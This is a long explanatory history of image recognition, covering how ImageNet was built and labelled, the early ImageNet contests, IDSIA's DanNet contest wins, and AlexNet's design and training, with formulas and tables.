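A mentor told Fei-Fei Li in 2007 that she had taken the idea for ImageNet "way too far". Labelling the images was the main practical obstacle. Li planned to hire Princeton undergraduates, but she and her student Jia Deng calculated that the work would take more than 18 years. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people around the world to do small tasks, reduced this to about two years.

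### Collecting and checking the photographs

Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009), in *ImageNet*, describe how they filled each category:

1. They sent the category's WordNet synonyms to several image search engines. Each engine returned at most about a thousand pictures per query, so they also added words from the parent category ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.
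2. They removed duplicates, which left more than 10,000 candidates per category on average. Only about one search result in ten shows the right object, so this was roughly enough for their goal of 500 to 1,000 good pictures per category.
3. Workers on Mechanical Turk read the category's definition and marked the pictures that contained the object, however cluttered the scene.
4. Several workers judged each picture, and it entered the collection only if a convincing majority accepted it.

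The number of votes needed depended on the category. At least ten people voted on a sample of pictures from each category, and the team used their answers to calculate how likely a picture was to belong there, given any combination of votes. A single "yes" made it 85% likely that a picture showed a cat, but only 69% likely that it showed a Burmese cat. Three "yes" votes raised these figures to 99% and 90%. People kept voting on each remaining picture until the probability passed a set threshold.

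A separate group of people then checked 80 categories and found 99.7% of the pictures correctly labelled. Northcutt and colleagues later estimated that at least 6% of the labels in the contest's validation set were wrong. The two figures partly measure different things. If a picture shows a strawberry and an apple, the label "strawberry" passes the original check, but Northcutt and colleagues counted a label as wrong if another category fitted the picture equally well.

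The 2009 paper does not give the cost. In her memoir, Li describes the lab's finances as on a "knife-edge" throughout the two years of labelling, though the lab could afford to have three people look at each picture in the final collection. For 14 million pictures, that is 42 million judgements, not counting those on rejected pictures. About 49,000 workers in 167 countries sorted through 160 million candidate pictures.

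### Larger than earlier collections

The version that Deng and colleagues published in 2009 covered twelve branches of WordNet, including mammals, birds and vehicles. It was already about 100 times as large as the labelled sets that most researchers used:

| Collection | Categories | Images | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech 101 | 101 | 9,000 | Few images per category |
| PASCAL VOC 2010 | 20 | 19,737 | Few categories |
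| LabelMe | About 200 | 30,000 | Few images per category |
| Tiny Images | About 80,000 | 80 million | 32 by 32 pixels, and only 10–25% correct |
| ImageNet in 2009 | 5,247 | 3.2 million | No object outlines |
| ImageNet by 2014 | 21,841 | 14.2 million | Outlines for only some images |

The team had hoped to reach 50 million images within two years.

They also tested whether a large, clean collection helped a program recognise 16 kinds of animal. One simple method shrank every picture to 32 by 32 pixels and chose the most common category among the pictures most similar to the new one. This method did better with checked pictures than with raw search results. Another method compared SIFT descriptors from full-resolution pictures, and did much better with the whole collection than with only 100 pictures per category. Even with 100 per category, it beat the simple method using the whole collection.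 In this test, the detail in each picture and the way a program described it mattered more than the number of pictures.

The main computer vision conference accepted the 2009 paper only for a poster session, where researchers discuss a printed summary with people who stop by. Li found this a letdown after so much work. She later said that before ImageNet "people did not believe in data".

### The contest's rules

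To attract more interest, Li and her colleagues turned part of ImageNet into a competition. It first ran in 2010 alongside PASCAL VOC, an established contest with 20 categories. Russakovsky and colleagues give the size of the new one:

- The organisers chose 1,000 categories, none of which contained another. In the first year they picked them at random and then removed the most obscure.
- Teams trained on 1,261,406 images, with between 668 and 3,047 in each category.
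- They could tune their systems on 50,000 validation images.
- The test used 150,000 more images, 150 per category. The organisers collected these specially and kept the labels secret until after the contest.

The main score was top-5 error. Random guessing would give 99.5%, and the organisers' own simple program had an error of 80%, according to Berg, Li and Deng's *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2010* (2010). More than 150 people or groups registered, but only 11 teams submitted results. Averaged over all the entries, the error was 12% for odometers and 92% for logwood trees.

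### How the 2010 winner worked

A team from the electronics company NEC, the University of Illinois and Rutgers University won with an error of 28.2%. Xerox Research Centre Europe came second with 33.6%, and the University of Tokyo was third with 44.6%. In Lin, Lv and colleagues (2010), in *ImageNet classification*, the winners describe a system with four stages:

1. **Descriptors.** The program measured thousands of small, overlapping patches in each picture. Some measurements recorded the directions of edges, as SIFT does, and others recorded texture by comparing each pixel with its neighbours.
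2. **Coding.** It compared each patch with a "codebook" of typical patches and described it in terms of those.
3. **Pooling.** It merged the codes of all the patches into one list of numbers for the whole picture, and did the same for several regions, so that some information about position survived.
4. **Classification.** It fed the resulting list to 1,000 linear support vector machines, one per category.

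The simplest form of coding, known as a bag of visual words, replaces each patch with the closest entry in the codebook and counts how often each entry occurs. This loses information, because a patch halfway between two entries counts as only one of them. The NEC team used local coordinate coding, which describes a patch x as a mixture of codebook entries b_i with weights z_i, chosen to minimise:

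½‖x − Σ_i z_i·b_i‖² + λ Σ_i |z_i|·‖x − b_i‖²

The first term is small when the mixture closely matches the patch. The second penalises using distant entries, and λ sets how strongly. A patch might be represented as 0.6 of one entry, 0.4 of another and none of the thousands of others.

Solving such problems exactly was too slow. With 8,192 codebook entries, sparse coding, a related method, took about ten minutes per picture, or 23 years for 1.2 million pictures. Lin and colleagues found the few nearest entries and fitted weights for only those, which took two seconds per picture. This would still have taken 28 days on one machine, so they divided the work among about 100 processes and finished within a day, even with a codebook twice as large.

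In the last stage, each support vector machine multiplies a picture's numbers by its own weights and adds them up to give a score. Training minimises:

(λ/2)‖w‖² + max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b))

Here x is the picture's list of numbers, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and y is 1 if the picture belongs to the category and −1 if not. A picture of a terrier that scores 0.3 for "terrier" gets a penalty of 0.7, and one that scores above 1 gets none. The first term keeps the weights small, which widens the margin between the category and everything else.

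The contest had about 120 times as many training images as PASCAL VOC and 50 times as many categories, so the team estimated that a method that took one hour on PASCAL VOC would take 250 days on ImageNet. They therefore updated the weights after each image and kept a running average, which gave good results after only five passes through the training images. Even so, training took about two days on two eight-core machines for the more compact features and a week on three such machines for the larger ones.

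The AlexNet paper describes the winning entry as an average of six sparse-coding models. Three of the six sets of features used local coordinate coding, and the other three used super-vector coding, which also records how patches differ from the codebook entries. The six sets together took up about 4.4 terabytes.

The winning team won because it combined different types of coding. An entry from the same team that used only one type had an error of 34.6%, slightly worse than Xerox's 33.6%, according to the results ImageNet published.

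### Fisher vectors and the 2011 contest

Xerox won in 2011 with Fisher vectors, the method it had used the year before. Sánchez and Perronnin, in *High-Dimensional Signature Compression for Large-Scale Image Classification*, explain how these extend the bag of visual words. A Gaussian mixture, the same kind of model that speech recognisers used, takes the place of the codebook. Each of its curves i has a centre μ_i, a spread σ_i and a weight w_i. For a picture with T patches, the Fisher vector records two things about each curve:

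(1 / T√w_i) Σ_t γ_t(i) · (x_t − μ_i)/σ_i

(1 / T√(2w_i)) Σ_t γ_t(i) · [(x_t − μ_i)²/σ_i² − 1]

The number γ_t(i) is the degree to which patch t belongs to curve i. The first formula measures how far the picture's patches lie from the curve's centre on average, and the second measures whether they are more or less spread out than usual. Suppose a curve has centre 10 and spread 2, and a patch with value 13 belongs entirely to it. The patch adds 1.5 to the first sum and 1.25 to the second, whereas a bag of visual words would only count one more patch.

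Sánchez and Perronnin used 64 measurements per patch, 1,024 curves and four image regions, which gives 2 × 64 × 1,024 × 4 = 524,288 numbers per picture. Uncompressed, these take up 2 megabytes, or about 2.8 terabytes for the contest's images. The program can shrink them by splitting the list into groups of eight numbers and replacing each group with the closest of 256 stored patterns, which reduces each group from 256 bits to 8. Leaving out curves to which no patch belonged saved about half of the remaining space. In one test, this compression allowed the whole training set to fit in one machine's memory.

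Their experiments also showed that extra training data helped more when the model had more curves, and so more adjustable numbers. On a set of Flickr photographs, they increased the number of training images from 45,000 to 926,000. Average precision, a measure of how well a program ranks the right pictures first, rose by 0.6 percentage points with 16 curves and by 5.3 with 256.

Two almost identical error figures for Xerox's method are easy to confuse:

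| Test | Top-5 error |
|---|---|
| 2011 contest, as reported by Russakovsky and colleagues | 25.8% |
| 2010 contest images, as later published by Sánchez and Perronnin | 25.7% |

The first figure is the winning result from the 2011 contest, for which the organisers changed 321 of the categories and used 100,000 new test images. The second was not a contest entry, but it can be compared directly with the 28.2% of 2010 because both come from the same test images. A year of work on hand-designed features had therefore removed about a tenth of the errors. Much of Xerox's accuracy came from adding colour, since the error with edge measurements alone was 32.1%.

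### Why no deep network won

Four teams took part in the 2011 classification contest, down from 11. Understanding AI reports that Li began to wonder whether the critics had been right and ImageNet was too much for most algorithms.

The results could not settle that question, because nobody had tried a deep network. The closest entry in 2010 came from the Harbin Institute of Technology, which used a neural network to shorten its lists of SIFT and other features. Its error was 98.8% in the contest's published results and 78.7% in the organisers' later paper. Ruslan Salakhutdinov, who had written one of the 2006 pretraining papers with Hinton, was on an MIT team whose error was 54.4%. The team combined several sets of image features and, according to one of its entries, he merged the scores by logistic regression, which has no hidden layers.

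Several groups had some of what they needed to enter a deep network in the contest. By the end of 2009, Scherer and Behnke in Bonn had a fast GPU program for convolutional networks. They reported a speed of 34 milliseconds per image for a large network. At that speed, one pass through the contest's training set would have taken about 12 hours, and 50 passes about 25 days. The contest timetable (ImageNet, 2010) left 17 weeks between the release of the training images and the final deadline. A group with a GPU could have finished a few full runs in that time but would have had little chance to try different designs.

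Hinton's group in Toronto also had GPUs, but Krizhevsky's convolutional networks of 2010 worked on 32-by-32-pixel images. IDSIA's record network that year was a plain perceptron, which was unsuited to photographs. By the second deadline, in October 2011, IDSIA's convolutional networks had won a traffic-sign contest, so it is harder to argue that every group lacked the technical means. A team would still have had to risk months of work on a method that most vision researchers had dismissed.

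The organisers had also made the usual approach easier by giving every team ready-made SIFT features for all the images, so even a small group could enter without processing a million photographs. These features were of little use to a network meant to learn its own features from pixels.

By October 2011 ImageNet had been public for more than two years, so a large labelled collection was not enough to bring about the shift to deep learning. Adding a GPU was not enough either. In 2011 the University of Amsterdam used one to train a support vector machine on hand-designed features for its entry in a new task, locating objects in pictures.

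## DanNet and the image contests of 2011 and 2012

While the ImageNet entrants were refining hand-designed features, the IDSIA group moved from plain networks to convolutional ones. These networks, later known as DanNet after Dan Cireşan, won four image contests between May 2011 and September 2012.

### The program of January 2011

Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011), in *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, described a GPU program for training convolutional networks. Earlier programs of this kind had fixed much of the network's design to suit the card. Here the user could choose the number of layers, the number and size of the filters, how many pixels a filter skips between positions, and which maps connect to which. A map is the grid of outputs that one filter produces, and its width follows from the user's choices:

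M = (M_below − K) / (S + 1) + 1

where M_below is the width of the map below, K the width of the filter and S the number of pixels skipped. A filter 5 pixels wide that skips one pixel at a time turns a map 29 units wide into one 13 units wide.

The program updated the weights after every image, as the group's 2010 program had done. Even a single image requires enough calculations in a convolutional network to occupy a GPU. One of the group's larger networks had 270,000 units in its first layer (300 maps of 30 by 30), and the GPU could compute each unit in its own thread.

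The backward pass was harder to organise because several units in one layer send error signals to the same unit below, and threads that write to the same place in memory have to wait for each other. Cireşan and colleagues instead had each thread take one lower unit, work out which upper units it feeds, and collect their error signals.

Between the convolutional layers they used max-pooling, which divides each map into small blocks and keeps only the largest output in each. A block with outputs of 0.1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2 becomes 0.7, and it stays 0.7 if the pattern moves by a pixel within the block. During training, only the unit with the largest output receives an error signal. *2011*, a blog post about DanNet (Schmidhuber, 2021), traces max-pooling to a 1990 speech recognition network.

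The GPU program was more than 60 times as fast as the group's program for an ordinary processor on the largest networks, and just over 10 times as fast on small ones. For the largest networks, this cut one pass through the training images from more than 35 hours to 35 minutes. The processor program was "compiler-optimized", which suggests that the group had not tuned it by hand. The group later said that such comparisons were with serial code, which uses one core at a time. If that was true here, using all four of the processor's cores could have reduced the speed-up from 60 to about 15.

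The speed also made it practical to repeat experiments. The group trained one large network 100 times from different random weights. At five passes each, the 100 runs would take about 12 days on one GPU and two years with the CPU program.

### Results on three benchmarks

Cireşan and colleagues tested the program on digits, toys and small photographs:

| Benchmark | Content | Training images | Test images | Error | Best earlier error |
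|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 10,000 | 0.35% | 0.35% |
| NORB | Toys, photographed in stereo | 24,300 | 24,300 | 2.53% | 2.87% |
| CIFAR-10 | Colour photographs in ten categories, 32 by 32 pixels | 50,000 | 10,000 | 19.51% | 20.40% |

NORB comes in two versions, and the table gives the sizes for the one with plain backgrounds. The 2.53% error rate is almost certainly for that version too, because a year later the group gave 5% as the previous best on the version with cluttered backgrounds. Ciresan, Meier and colleagues reported the same three error rates later in 2011 at IJCAI, an AI conference, in *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification*.

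On MNIST the new network only matched the accuracy of the plain network of 2010, but it had far fewer weights and learned faster. Its error was below 1% after three passes through the training images, while the plain networks had needed 20 to 30.

The NORB result is weaker than it looks because the 2.53% error depended on a fixed first layer of hand-chosen filters that pick out contrast. Without that layer, the error was 4.71%, worse than the earlier record. Yet the paper's summary describes the network's feature extractors as "neither carefully designed nor pre-wired". The 2.53% is an average over 100 runs, which ranged from 1.72% to 3.69%.

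On CIFAR-10, most of the improvement came from data augmentation. Shifting the training images by up to 5% cut the error from 28.87% to 20.26%. Tripling the number of maps lowered it only to 19.51%, and quadrupling them did not reduce it further.

### Averaging over differently prepared images

In 2012, the group presented a committee version of DanNet at CVPR, the leading computer vision conference. In *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012) trained several networks, or "columns", on differently preprocessed copies of the same images and averaged their outputs, as the group's 2011 committee of plain networks had done. Suppose one network sees a badly written 9 and assigns a probability of 0.45 to 9 and 0.55 to 4, while two others each assign 0.8 to 9 and 0.2 to 4. The average probability for 9 is 0.68, so the committee corrects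 the first network's mistake.

For MNIST they again used the original digits and six resized versions, and trained five networks on each of the seven versions. The 35 networks had an average error of 0.44%, while the committee had an error of 0.23%, or 23 misclassified digits. For 20 of those, its second prediction was correct. A single network trained on all seven versions had an error of 0.52%, so the extra versions helped only when separate networks were trained on them.

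The same method lowered the error on CIFAR-10 much further. Eight networks averaged 17.42% error individually and reached 11.21% as a committee, compared with 18.50% for the best method from outside the group. On the cluttered version of NORB, with 291,600 training images, a committee of four networks reached 2.70%.

### Chinese characters, May 2011

DanNet won two image contests in 2011 and two in 2012. Hsu places all four wins in 2011, which makes DanNet's lead over AlexNet look longer than it was.

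The first was a contest in reading handwritten Chinese, held for the document analysis conference ICDAR. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2011) report in *ICDAR 2011 Chinese handwriting recognition competition* that eight groups submitted 25 systems for four tasks, and that the organisers tested them on unpublished data. IDSIA won the task of recognising single characters from scanned images, with 92.18% correct. Schmidhuber dates the win to 15 May 2011.

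The task has 3,755 categories, and many characters differ by only a stroke or two. On a public dataset from the same source, with 938,679 training images, Cireşan and colleagues later reported an error of 6.5%, compared with 10.01% for the best earlier method. One pass through those images took 3.4 hours on a GPU, and they estimated that full training without a GPU would have taken more than a year.

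Zhang, Bengio and Liu (2016) recall that all the entries in the previous contest, in 2010, had used traditional methods. After IDSIA's win, deep learning gradually came to dominate the series.

### Traffic signs, August 2011

The second contest used photographs of German road signs. The organisers, at the Ruhr University in Bochum and the University of Copenhagen, filmed about ten hours of driving and cut out 51,840 images of more than 1,700 signs, in 43 categories. Each sign appears in 30 images, taken as the car approached it. They put all 30 images of each sign together in either the training data or the test data, so that no program could succeed by remembering a particular sign.

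More than 20 teams took part in an online first round, which was nearly a tie. *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2011) lists 98.98% correct for IDSIA and 98.97% for Pierre Sermanet and Yann LeCun of New York University, a difference of about one image. Both teams used convolutional networks. IDSIA's entry also averaged in the outputs of a small plain network trained on hand-designed edge features.

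For the final, held at a neural network conference in California in August, IDSIA dropped the plain network and used a committee of 25 convolutional ones. Five were trained on the original images and five on each of four versions with adjusted contrast. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012), in *Man vs. Computer*, report the results on 12,630 new images:

| Entrant | Correct | Images wrong (approx.) |
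|---|---|---|
| IDSIA's committee | 99.46% | 68 |
| Best person | 99.22% | 99 |
| Average person | 98.84% | 147 |
| Sermanet and LeCun's convolutional network | 98.31% | 213 |
| Random forest on edge features | 96.14% | 488 |
| Linear classifier on edge features | 95.68% | 546 |

IDSIA made a third as many errors as the next program, a much clearer win than in the first round.

### What "better than humans" meant

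The organisers measured the average human performance and that of a strong individual. For the average, they divided the 12,630 test images among 32 people, about 400 each. Participants saw each image at its original size, enlarged, and enlarged with more contrast, and classified it by clicking one of 43 buttons. To find a strong individual, the organisers tested eight people on the same 500 images, and the best of them classified the full test set over several sessions.

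When Schmidhuber said DanNet performed "twice as good" as people, he was comparing it with average human performance. It made about 31% fewer errors than the best person. Stallkamp and colleagues found this difference statistically significant (p = 0.014), but the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. Their test treats the images as independent, although they show only about 421 individual signs, with 30 images of each. A single overexposed sign caused more than 15% of the DanNet committee's errors.

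People made most of their errors on small, blurred images. Speed limit signs, whose digits are hard to read at low resolution, accounted for more than 70% of the best person's errors. That person made no mistakes on signs more than 45 pixels across. The committee did slightly worse than the best person on triangular danger signs and on signs with a unique shape, such as the stop sign, which the person classified without error.

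The experiment therefore showed that a program could beat people at naming a sign in a single cropped image. It did not test finding signs in a street scene, where a driver sees a sign repeatedly and in context as it gets closer.

### Brain tissue, spring 2012

In the third contest, programs had to trace the outlines of nerve cells in electron microscope images of a fruit fly larva. There were only 30 training images, each 512 by 512 pixels, but experts had marked every pixel as cell or boundary, which gave almost 8 million labelled pixels.

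Counting wrong pixels would be a poor way to score such a map. A gap of one pixel in a boundary joins two cells into one, while a boundary that is slightly too thick does no harm. Arganda-Carreras, Turaga and colleagues (2015), in *Crowdsourcing the creation of image segmentation algorithms for connectomics*, explain the score they used instead:

V = Σ_ij p_ij² / (½ Σ_i s_i² + ½ Σ_j t_j²)

Here s_i is the share of pixels in region i of the program's map, t_j the share in cell j of the experts' map, and p_ij the share in both. A perfect map scores 1. If a single cell fills the image and the program splits that cell in half, the score is 0.5 / (0.25 + 0.5), or 0.67.

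IDSIA had never worked with such images. It took the lead on 24 February 2012 and held it until the deadline on 1 March, finishing first of 13 teams with a score of 0.944, against 0.929 for the runner-up. The uncertainty in each score was about 0.01, so the lead was narrow. On another measure the organisers tried afterwards, IDSIA and a team from Utah were practically level, at 0.968 and 0.967.

The win still had a large effect on the field of brain-circuit mapping. Researchers there had been sceptical when a group first proposed convolutional networks for the task in 2007, but the networks had become a dominant method by the time of a 2014 conference. Arganda-Carreras and colleagues think the turning point may have been the workshop where they announced IDSIA's win.

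### Dividing cells, September 2012

In the fourth contest, entrants had to find dividing cells in images of breast cancer tissue. Doctors count these cells to help grade the tumour. The images came from five patients. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Mitosis Detection in Breast Cancer Histopathology Images Using Faster R-CNN* reports 35 training images with 226 dividing cells and 15 test images with 101.

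Cireşan, Giusti and colleagues, in *Mitosis Detection in Breast Cancer Histology Images with Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks to classify each pixel from the patch of image around it, then cleaned up the result with simple processing. Their winning score was 0.782, according to *Deep Learning for Semantic Segmentation vs. Classification in Computational Pathology*. This is an F-score, which combines the share of detections that are right (P) with the share of dividing cells found (R):

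F = 2PR / (P + R)

If precision and recall were equal, a score of 0.782 would mean finding 79 of the 101 cells and raising 22 false alarms. Cireşan and colleagues write that they won by a significant margin, but with so few cells from five patients, the contest gave little evidence of how well the method would work on other people's tissue.

Schmidhuber (2012) dates DanNet's fourth contest win to 10 September 2012 and calls it the first by a neural network in a medical imaging contest. AlexNet won the ImageNet contest weeks later, so DanNet's win had almost no time to influence vision researchers.

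### Why computer vision did not follow

Hsu's explanation is that DanNet won on smaller data sets. This is clearly true of three of the contests, but the Chinese character contest is an exception. Its public data set had about three-quarters as many training images as the ImageNet contest and nearly four times as many categories, but it contained no natural scenes. Each image showed one centred character in shades of grey, which Cireşan and colleagues shrank to fit 48 by 48 pixels. A vision researcher could accept that a network recognises characters well and still doubt that it could recognise objects in natural scenes.

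A contest with only thirty training images helped persuade researchers who map brain circuits to change methods, because it tested the problem they were working on. None of DanNet's four contests tested the recognition of objects in ordinary photographs. Older methods also did fairly well on traffic signs, where even a linear classifier got more than 95% right.

The strongest evidence for those researchers was the committee's result on the natural photographs of CIFAR-10, where it made 39% fewer errors than the best rival method. But the pictures were tiny and covered only ten categories, and the committee paper was not presented at CVPR until the summer of 2012. Schmidhuber writes that it "helped to spread the word" there. Because AlexNet won that autumn, we cannot know how much further the news would have spread without AlexNet.

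Schmidhuber puts more weight on the response outside universities, describing "tremendous interest from industry" from 2011. His main example is the steelmaker ArcelorMittal, for which the group improved the detection of steel defects. This is evidence that the method was useful, but companies' interest did not change what vision researchers published.

The Toronto group knew of the work. In their 2012 paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues call AlexNet's layout somewhat similar to the multi-column networks of Cireşan and colleagues, except that AlexNet's columns are not independent. AlexNet's columns were two halves of one network, which ran on separate GPUs and exchanged results at certain layers, while DanNet's were complete networks combined only by averaging their outputs.

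## AlexNet and the ImageNet contest of 2012

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional network in the ImageNet contest under the team name SuperVision. Their winning entry had a top-5 error of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The network, later named AlexNet after Krizhevsky, was similar in structure to the digit-reading networks of the 1990s. One that LeCun described in 1998 had about 60,000 weights, according to Understanding AI, while AlexNet had 60 million.

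### How the project began

The idea came from Sutskever, who traces it to 2010 in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview *Ilya Sutskever*. That year, James Martens trained a ten-layer network from random weights with his new optimiser. People recognise an object in about a tenth of a second, and a neuron can fire only about ten times in that period. Sutskever reasoned that a ten-layer network should be able to recognise objects too, if it was big enough and had enough labelled examples. The analogy suggests at most that a suitable network exists, but Martens's result gave Sutskever a reason to think that training could find it.

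Sutskever's main doubt was whether anyone had enough computing power. Krizhevsky resolved this doubt by writing cuda-convnet, which Sutskever calls "insanely fast" GPU code for convolutional networks. He first used it on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories. According to Hsu, Sutskever persuaded him in 2011 to try ImageNet, with Hinton as principal investigator. Krizhevsky extended the program to use several GPUs and ran it on a computer with two Nvidia cards in his bedroom at his parents' house. Hinton later told the museum that Sutskever "thought we should do it" and Krizhevsky "made it work".

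Krizhevsky spent the next year adjusting the network and retraining it. The team's published top-1 error rates on the 2010 contest's images show some of the progress. In July 2012, *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) reported 42.4% for a network trained on a single graphics card, already better than the 45.7% of the best published method. The conference that accepted the AlexNet paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, still lists an early abstract that gives 39.7%. The final paper reports 37.5%.

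### The network, layer by layer

Krizhevsky scaled and cropped every photograph to 256 by 256 pixels and subtracted the average training image. The network then took a patch of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, and passed it through eight layers of weights:

| Layer | Design | Outputs | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 filters of 11 by 11, moving 4 pixels at a time | 55 × 55 × 96 | 35,000 |
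| 2 | 256 filters of 5 by 5 | 27 × 27 × 256 | 307,000 |
| 3 | 384 filters of 3 by 3 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 885,000 |
| 4 | 384 filters of 3 by 3 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 664,000 |
| 5 | 256 filters of 3 by 3 | 13 × 13 × 256 | 442,000 |
| 6 | Fully connected | 4,096 | 37.7 million |
| 7 | Fully connected | 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| 8 | Fully connected | 1,000 | 4.1 million |

The weight counts follow from the published filter sizes. Max-pooling after layers 1, 2 and 5 roughly halves the width of the maps each time, so layer 6 receives 256 maps of 6 by 6, or 9,216 numbers. The published image width of 224 pixels is inconsistent with the other sizes, because a filter 11 pixels wide that moves four pixels at a time would have 54.25 positions across it. A width of 227 pixels would give the 55 in the table.

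AlexNet's five convolutional layers hold about 4% of the weights but account for more than nine-tenths of the multiplications, because they reuse each weight at every position. The fully connected layers hold the other weights and use each one once per image. Their many weights take up memory and make it easy for the network to memorise its training images.

The last layer gives each category k a score z_k, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

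p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

With three categories and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training raises the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. The team pointed out in the slides for its contest talk, also called *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, that probabilities from several networks can be averaged directly, while scores from support vector machines have to be put on a common scale first.

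### Two cards

Each of Krizhevsky's GTX 580 cards had 3 GB of memory, too little for the network he wanted to train. He put half of each layer's filters on each card and limited how much data passed between the cards. Filters in layers 2, 4 and 5 took input only from the maps on their own card, while filters in layer 3 and units in the fully connected layers took input from both cards.

Krizhevsky and colleagues compared this network with a one-card version that had half as many filters in most of the convolutional layers. The two-card network had a top-5 error 1.2 percentage points lower and took slightly less time to train. The comparison understates the benefit a little because the one-card version kept all the filters in layer 5, which gave it about as many weights in total as the two-card network.

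Splitting the network between two graphics cards had the odd side effect of making its first-layer filters specialise. In every run, those on one card learned to detect mostly edges and patterns regardless of colour, and those on the other mostly colours.

### ReLUs, normalisation and pooling

Krizhevsky and colleagues ranked the network's unusual features by importance and put ReLUs first. Nair and Hinton had introduced these units to the Toronto group in 2010 to improve recognition, but in AlexNet their main benefit was faster training. On CIFAR-10, a four-layer convolutional network with ReLUs reached 25% training error six times faster than the same network with hyperbolic tangent units. The team chose the best learning rate for each network, so the comparison was reasonably fair.

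The experiment measured how quickly a small network fits its training images, so it doesn't show how well a large network recognises new ones. If the same factor applied to AlexNet, a training run of five to six days would have taken about a month, and Krizhevsky could have tried only a handful of designs in the year before the contest.

ReLUs have no upper limit, and the team found that it helped to scale down a unit's output when other filters responded strongly at the same position. They called this response normalisation. If a_i is the output of filter i at some position, the next layer receives:

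b_i = a_i / (2 + 0.0001 · Σ_j a_j²)^0.75

The sum runs over five filters, normally filter i and the two on either side of it in an arbitrary order. An output of 100 becomes 44 if the other four filters output zero, and 23 if they also output 100. A strong response therefore stays larger when the neighboring filters respond weakly. The normalization lowered the top-5 error by 1.2 percentage points, and on CIFAR-10 it cut a smaller network's error from 13% to 11%.

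Max-pooling usually divides a feature map into separate blocks, but AlexNet used blocks three units wide placed two units apart, so neighbouring blocks overlapped. This lowered the top-5 error by 0.3 percentage points compared with separate blocks two units wide.

### Too many weights for the labels

Each training label picked one category out of 1,000, which takes about 10 bits of information, so the 1.2 million labels carried about 12 million bits in total. The network had 60 million weights, so without countermeasures it would have memorised its training images.

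The simplest countermeasure to overfitting was to train on random patches. Each time the program used a photograph, it cut a random 224-by-224-pixel patch from the 256-by-256-pixel image and sometimes mirrored it. The team counted 32 × 32 × 2 = 2,048 versions of each photograph. These versions are far more alike than 2,048 separate photographs would be, but the team wrote that they would have had to use a much smaller network without them. They gave no error figure for a network trained without the patches.

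They did measure a related step in testing. Averaging the network's predictions for ten patches of each test image (the four corners, the centre and their mirror images) lowered the top-5 error from 18.3% to 17.0%.

Another form of augmentation changed the colours of the images. The team worked out the main directions in which pixel colours vary across the training set, such as from dark to light. Each time the program used an image, it shifted the colours of all its pixels by the same small random amount along those directions. This helped train the network to recognise a terrier, for example, in dimmer or yellower light. The colour changes reduced the top-1 error by more than one percentage point.

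The computer's main processor did all this while the graphics cards trained on earlier images, so the extra examples added no training time. According to the slides, the photographs took up only 27 GB on disk.

### Dropout

The fully connected layers needed a stronger remedy, and the team used dropout, which Hinton's group had introduced that July. It works as follows in AlexNet:

1. For each training image, the program switches off every unit in layers 6 and 7 with a probability of one half.
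2. The units that are off pass nothing on and receive no error signal, so their weights stay the same for that image.
3. For the next image, the program makes a new random choice.
4. In testing, all the units are on, and the program halves their outputs.

Halving the outputs in testing keeps a unit's total input about the same as in training. For example, a unit might receive 0.6 from each of ten units below it when they are on. About five of them are on at a time in training, for a total of about 3, and all ten at half strength in testing also give 3.

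Hinton and colleagues say dropout helps by reducing what they call co-adaptation. In an ordinary network, a unit can learn to correct the mistakes of a few particular other units, which works on the training images but fails on new ones. With dropout, those other units are often missing, so each unit has to learn something useful in many different combinations. Dropout can also be seen as a way to average many networks with little computation. The 8,192 units in layers 6 and 7 can be on or off in 2^8,192 combinations, each a different network sharing the same weights. Halving the units' outputs during testing approximates the average of these networks' predictions, and gives their geometric mean exactly for networks with a single hidden layer.

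The AlexNet paper reports only that the network overfitted substantially without dropout, and that dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps. The July paper gives figures for other tasks. On MNIST, the best plain network trained without pretraining or distorted images had made 160 errors. Dropout and a limit on the size of each unit's weights reduced this to about 130, and dropping a fifth of the pixels as well reduced it to about 110. On the TIMIT speech benchmark, dropout reduced the error from 22.7% to 19.7%.

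The July paper also reports that top-1 error on ImageNet fell from 48.6% to 42.4% with dropout. According to an appendix, the network without dropout also lacked the two large fully connected layers, because without dropout they overfitted so badly that they made results worse. The gain of 6.2 points therefore comes from dropout and those layers together. In AlexNet, the same two layers hold nearly nine-tenths of the weights, so dropout made most of the network usable.

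### Five to six days of training

The program changed the weights after every 128 images, using a rule with two additions to plain backpropagation:

v ← 0.9·v − 0.0005·ε·w − ε·∂L/∂w

w ← w + v

Here L is the error averaged over the 128 images and ε is the learning rate. The term 0.9·v, called momentum, carries over most of the previous step. Steps grow to ten times their original size if the slope stays the same, and largely cancel if it keeps changing sign. The middle term, weight decay, pulls every weight slightly towards zero. Researchers normally used weight decay to prevent overfitting, but Krizhevsky and colleagues found that it also lowered the training error.

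AlexNet started with random weights that had a standard deviation of 0.01 in every layer, regardless of the layer's size. Most of the hidden layers also started with a bias of 1, which made most inputs to their ReLUs positive at first. If a ReLU's input is always negative, it outputs zero and its incoming weights don't change. The learning rate began at 0.01, and Krizhevsky divided it by ten three times, each time the error on the validation images stopped falling.

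Training took five to six days on two gaming cards. It involved about 90 passes through the 1.2 million images, or more than 200 images a second.

### The measured effects together

The paper gives separate figures for six features of the system, in percentage points of error saved:

| Feature | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|
| More filters, spread over two cards | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Response normalisation | 1.4 | 1.2 |
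| Overlapping pooling | 0.4 | 0.3 |
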